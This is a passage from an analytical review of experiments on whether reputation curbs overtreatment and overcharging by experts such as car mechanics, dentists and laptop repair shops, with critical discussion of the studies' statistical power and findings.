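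### Whether reputation has only helped or done nothing among people

Erlei and Meub contrast their mixed results with experiments on people, where they say reputation and verifiability consistently had positive effects or none. The human figures they reprint do not fit this well. When customers could recognise experts, their average profit in the market with neither rule fell from 1.21 to 0.94 points. Overtreatment rose from 8 to 10 percent in that market and from 13 to 19 percent under verifiability.

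None of these changes is statistically significant, so Erlei and Meub could fairly count them as null results. But their comparison leaves out the markets in which the computer assigned partners. Under verifiability, overtreatment in those markets rose from 5 to 12 percent, a statistically significant increase that contradicts the claim that every effect was positive or null. The increase is weak evidence of harm to customers, because undertreatment fell and customers' profits rose in the same market, though neither change was significant.

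## What field experiments with repair shops show

Most of the experts in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, who played the part briefly and knew when the game would end. A garage owner has years of training, earns a living from the business and expects to stay in it. If reputation works slowly or depends on professional habits, a laboratory game could easily miss its effect.

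Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a 2014 laboratory experiment by Beck and co-authors in which professional car mechanics gave unnecessary treatments significantly more often than students did. The gap shrank as they repeated the game and was no longer significant by the end. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that the mechanics brought a habit from work, where customers often notice undertreatment but seldom overtreatment. Experiments with students may therefore slightly understate how often mechanics overtreat, at least in early rounds. But this comparison doesn't show whether mechanics and students respond differently to reputation.

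Instead of running a laboratory experiment, researchers can visit real shops undercover with a car or computer in which they have planted faults. They then know what the customer needs, which is normally a major advantage of the laboratory.

### A driver who might come back

*Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (Schneider, 2012) reports the best-known test of this kind, based on 91 undercover visits to garages with a car that had a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail light. The driver asked for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price estimate.

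Schneider varied reputation by changing whether the mechanic could expect the customer to return. In one role, the driver said he was moving away and had moving boxes visible in the back of the car. In the other, he gave a home address near the garage and said he was looking for a local mechanic he could keep using.

According to Kerschbamer and Sutter's survey, about 30 percent of visits to garages led to completely unnecessary repairs, and in about 80 percent the mechanic missed at least one planted defect. (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a figure of more than half, but as a share of repairs, not visits.) *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), a blog post about 40 of Schneider's visits, reports that only 27 of the 40 garages found the loose cable, although he had told them that the car sometimes failed to start. Eleven mentioned the coolant, and ten recommended expensive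 repairs that were plainly unnecessary, such as a new battery or starter motor.

The prospect of repeat business made no significant difference to the defects found, the repairs recommended or the repair price. But the diagnosis fee was 37 percent lower for the supposed regular ($37.70) than for the driver who was leaving ($59.75). Because four outcomes were compared, this one difference could more easily be due to chance than if the fee had been the only outcome tested.

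If the fee difference is real, a simple explanation is that customers can compare garages' fees but cannot compare the quality of two diagnoses without paying for both. A mechanic who wants to win a regular customer will therefore cut the fee, and Schneider suggests that mechanics responded to reputation this way. Such a discount may help the customer, but it is a way of competing for business and is little evidence of honesty.

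The null result for repairs is weaker than it looks. If half of the 91 visits were in each role and repeat business halved the rate of unnecessary repairs from 30 to 15 percent, the difference would be significant only about two times in five. The chance of detecting such an effect may be even lower, because Rasch and Waibel note that Schneider pooled two studies. They give his overcharging rate for 51 visits, which leaves 40, the same number described in the blog post, so he may have varied the driver's role only in those 40. The chance would then be about one in five.

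The treatment was also mild. A mechanic may not believe that a stranger is looking for a regular garage, and a driver who is leaving town can still complain to friends or post a review. Schneider's comparison therefore measures the effect of one customer's possible return on a garage that already has a reputation to protect. Laboratory experiments, unlike this one, can compare experts who have a reputation with experts who have none.

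He also found that garages with more spare capacity at the time of the visit were more likely to recommend a repair, which suggests that mechanics do respond to incentives. An idle mechanic gains more from an extra job, and that gain is immediate and certain, unlike the future business of a customer who says he might come back.

Hints of a second opinion have been no more effective. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. In one condition, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. This reduced overtreatment slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. In German computer shops, Bindra and co-authors found that mentioning an earlier visit to another expert neither lowered the price nor led to more successful repairs.

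### Location and return visits

Rasch and Waibel used tests by the German Automobile Association rather than actors. The association had planted five faults in club members' cars and sent the cars for inspection. The sample contains 134 garages, tested in 2006 and from 2008 to 2010. Rasch and Waibel treated a location within 1.5 kilometres of a motorway as a sign that a garage had little concern for its reputation, because breakdown services tow stranded cars to the nearest garage and few of those drivers return.

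Garages near a motorway were 7.7 percentage points more likely to overcharge, after allowing for competition, finances and competence. The standard error is 3.9 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 15. Only six garages overcharged, three of the 38 near a motorway and three of the other 96. That raw difference is not significant (p = 0.23). The adjusted estimate was no longer significant when Rasch and Waibel added 25 garages from a single chain, though they also had to drop the measure of financial difficulty.

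Location is an indirect measure of reputation. The association sent its cars to garages near the owners' homes, so the mechanics had no particular reason to think that these customers were passing through. At most, the result shows that garages with many one-time customers come to treat all their customers worse. Rasch and Waibel argue that owners did not choose their sites with fraud in mind, since the garages that overcharged were 20 years old on average. But garages near motorways may differ from others in unmeasured ways.

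Return business clearly matters in another part of the motor trade, California's vehicle emissions testing. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) reports that customers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm where their vehicle had passed than to one where it had failed. Demand also depended on how often a firm failed other people's vehicles. These incentives are strong, and they work because every customer learns whether their vehicle passed.

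Customers don't necessarily reward honesty, however. A garage that sells repairs gains in the short run by failing cars, but it also has a reason to pass them, because it wants to keep its customers. *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, an earlier paper on the same market, examines why firms help vehicles pass. The owner of a car that pollutes too much is pleased with a false pass, but other people have to breathe the fumes. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that competition between testing firms increased this kind of fraud. Customers in these markets reward the verdict they want, which protects them well only against experts who exaggerate faults.

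### Do good ratings point to honest shops?

In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so that each computer beeped and showed only a black screen. The repair needs no parts, since the shop only has to push the modules back in. In a later survey, 28 of 30 shops called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose. The difficulty of the work therefore makes a high price hard to explain.

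The first wave covered 119 shops in five German cities in 2015 and 2016. The researchers randomly varied what customers wrote to the shops beforehand. Some customers passed on a guess from the internet about the cause, and others set a price limit. The table leaves out two shops that said they could not repair the computer.

| What the customer wrote | Shops | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cause or cost | 24 | €38.21 |
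| Correct guess (memory) | 24 | €44.85 |
| Limit of €50 | 23 | €47.09 |
| Wrong guess (main board) | 22 | €84.50 |
| Limit of €200 | 24 | €86.86 |

The average bill after a wrong guess is €67.10 without a single bill of €450, which raises it. Correct information did not lower customers' bills, but a wrong guess or a generous limit raised them considerably. Of the 46 shops that received one of those two messages, ten claimed to have done work unrelated to the planted fault, compared with five of the other 71. One shop with a limit of €200 charged €199 for soldering a hairline crack in the main board.

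This part of the experiment varied information, not reputation. Kerschbamer and colleagues looked up the shops' ratings on Google and Yelp afterwards. Shops with more negative reviews had charged significantly more, and shops with more positive reviews significantly less. They estimate that a shop's first negative review was associated with a price about €16 higher, other things being equal.

The link between negative reviews and higher prices was much stronger when the customer had given the shop an opening for fraud. When the customer gave no guess or limit, a shop's first negative review was associated with a price about €11 higher. When the customer gave a wrong guess or a high limit, the difference was €46. Since the researchers had assigned the messages at random, this suggests that badly rated shops took more advantage of a misinformed customer. This is the study's best evidence that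 ratings reflect honesty as well as price, though it comes from an unplanned analysis and from only 46 shops in the two relevant conditions.

Before the second wave in 2017, the researchers predicted that shops with worse ratings would charge more. They took the same laptops to all 58 repair shops in Berlin with at least three reviews, and every shop fixed the fault. Shops rated below the median charged an average of €59.52, and those above it €43.48. The €16 difference has a p-value of 0.05 in a one-sided test, a reasonable choice given the prediction, but the p-value would be about 0.10 in a two-sided test. The implied 95 percent confidence interval is about −€3 to €35.

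Some reviews were better guides to a shop's prices than others. Yelp uses software to label the reviews it rates as more reliable "recommended", and only 23 percent of reviews for the Berlin shops had that label. Negative recommended reviews were associated with higher prices and positive ones with lower prices. Among the other Yelp reviews, positive ones were associated with significantly higher prices, and Kerschbamer and colleagues suspect that some shops had written or ordered these reviews themselves. Positive Google reviews were associated with lower prices, but negative ones had no significant link to prices. These estimates all come from one regression with nine explanatory variables and 58 shops, so their exact sizes deserve little weight.

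Ratings predict prices even though customers can't tell whether a bill is fair. To see what customers were judging, two assistants each coded about 3,000 reviews. Unfriendliness and failed repairs affected star ratings most, and comments about price mattered less. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that shops which do well on the qualities customers can observe also cheat less where customers can't check.

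That is possible, but about a quarter of the reviews called the shop cheap. A customer who expected to pay €100 and pays €20 will be pleased without knowing whether €20 was fair, so low prices could produce good ratings even if honesty had no effect on them.

Nobody assigned these ratings at random, so we can't tell from them whether being rated makes a shop more honest. An honest owner may collect good reviews without thinking about them, and would charge the same if Yelp closed. Customers can still use the ratings to find that owner. Schneider tried to measure whether reputation changes a mechanic's behaviour, whereas the computer experiment measures whether it helps customers choose. Reputation can help customers choose even if it doesn't change how mechanics behave, much as customers in the laboratory can avoid cheats without reforming them.

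The better-rated computer shops charged less, whereas eBay sellers with good ratings often charge more for identical goods. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that a good name may be worth more where customers have to rely on trust, so shops would rather protect it than use it to raise prices, but they leave the question open. The simpler explanation, that customers give cheaper shops better ratings, fits the figures equally well.

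### What carries over from the laboratory

Repeat business has a weak effect on repairs, much as private histories do on undertreatment in the laboratory, though the frauds in the two settings look rather different.

In the two waves of the computer experiment, 174 of 177 shops repaired the laptop, whereas experts in the unregulated laboratory markets undertreated more than half of customers with major problems. A customer can switch a laptop on before paying, so a shop that leaves it broken will probably not be paid. These shops therefore work under something close to liability, and in the laboratory, private histories had no clear benefit once liability was in force. The unregulated game is a better model for services whose failure shows only later, as in much of medicine.

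Schneider's mechanics more likely missed defects through carelessness than greed, since a mechanic who overlooks low coolant loses the chance to sell a legitimate repair. This is not quite undertreatment as the laboratory game defines it, where the expert knows about the major problem and saves money by ignoring it. The garages in the German tests found 4.2 of five faults on average, probably because all five were on the manufacturers' inspection checklists. Reputation might still make mechanics look harder, but the standard game cannot show this because its diagnoses are free and always correct.

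Overcharging was much rarer in garages than in the laboratory, where experts in unregulated markets overcharged most of the customers they could. Rasch and Waibel found it in 4.5 percent of the garages they studied, and Schneider found it in three of 51 visits, by an average of $32. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because Rasch and Waibel counted only bills that listed more repairs than the garage had done, and could not detect inflated prices for repairs it had done. But mechanics may also prefer doing unnecessary repairs to billing for repairs they haven't done, because a customer can ask to see the old part.

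Like some student subjects, real experts can be honest without a reputation to protect. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment with 348 taxi rides in Athens, which has about 14,000 taxi drivers, so a driver and passenger were unlikely to meet again. Drivers overcharged 23 percent of passengers who spoke English and 6 percent of those who spoke Greek. Although drivers could keep whatever they overcharged, they charged more than three-quarters of the English speakers correctly.

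One clear advantage of testing reputation in the field is that there is no known last round. Schneider's mechanics had every opportunity to build a long relationship with the customer, and if they tried to, they did so through the fee. But an undercover researcher has to use faults simple enough for any competent expert to find, and in an old car even those leave some doubt, because a mechanic may honestly suspect a worn battery. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows what every customer needed and sees the same expert serve many of them. A researcher who visits a garage once cannot tell whether a mechanic who cheated always does so, or whether the cheating will lose the mechanic business.
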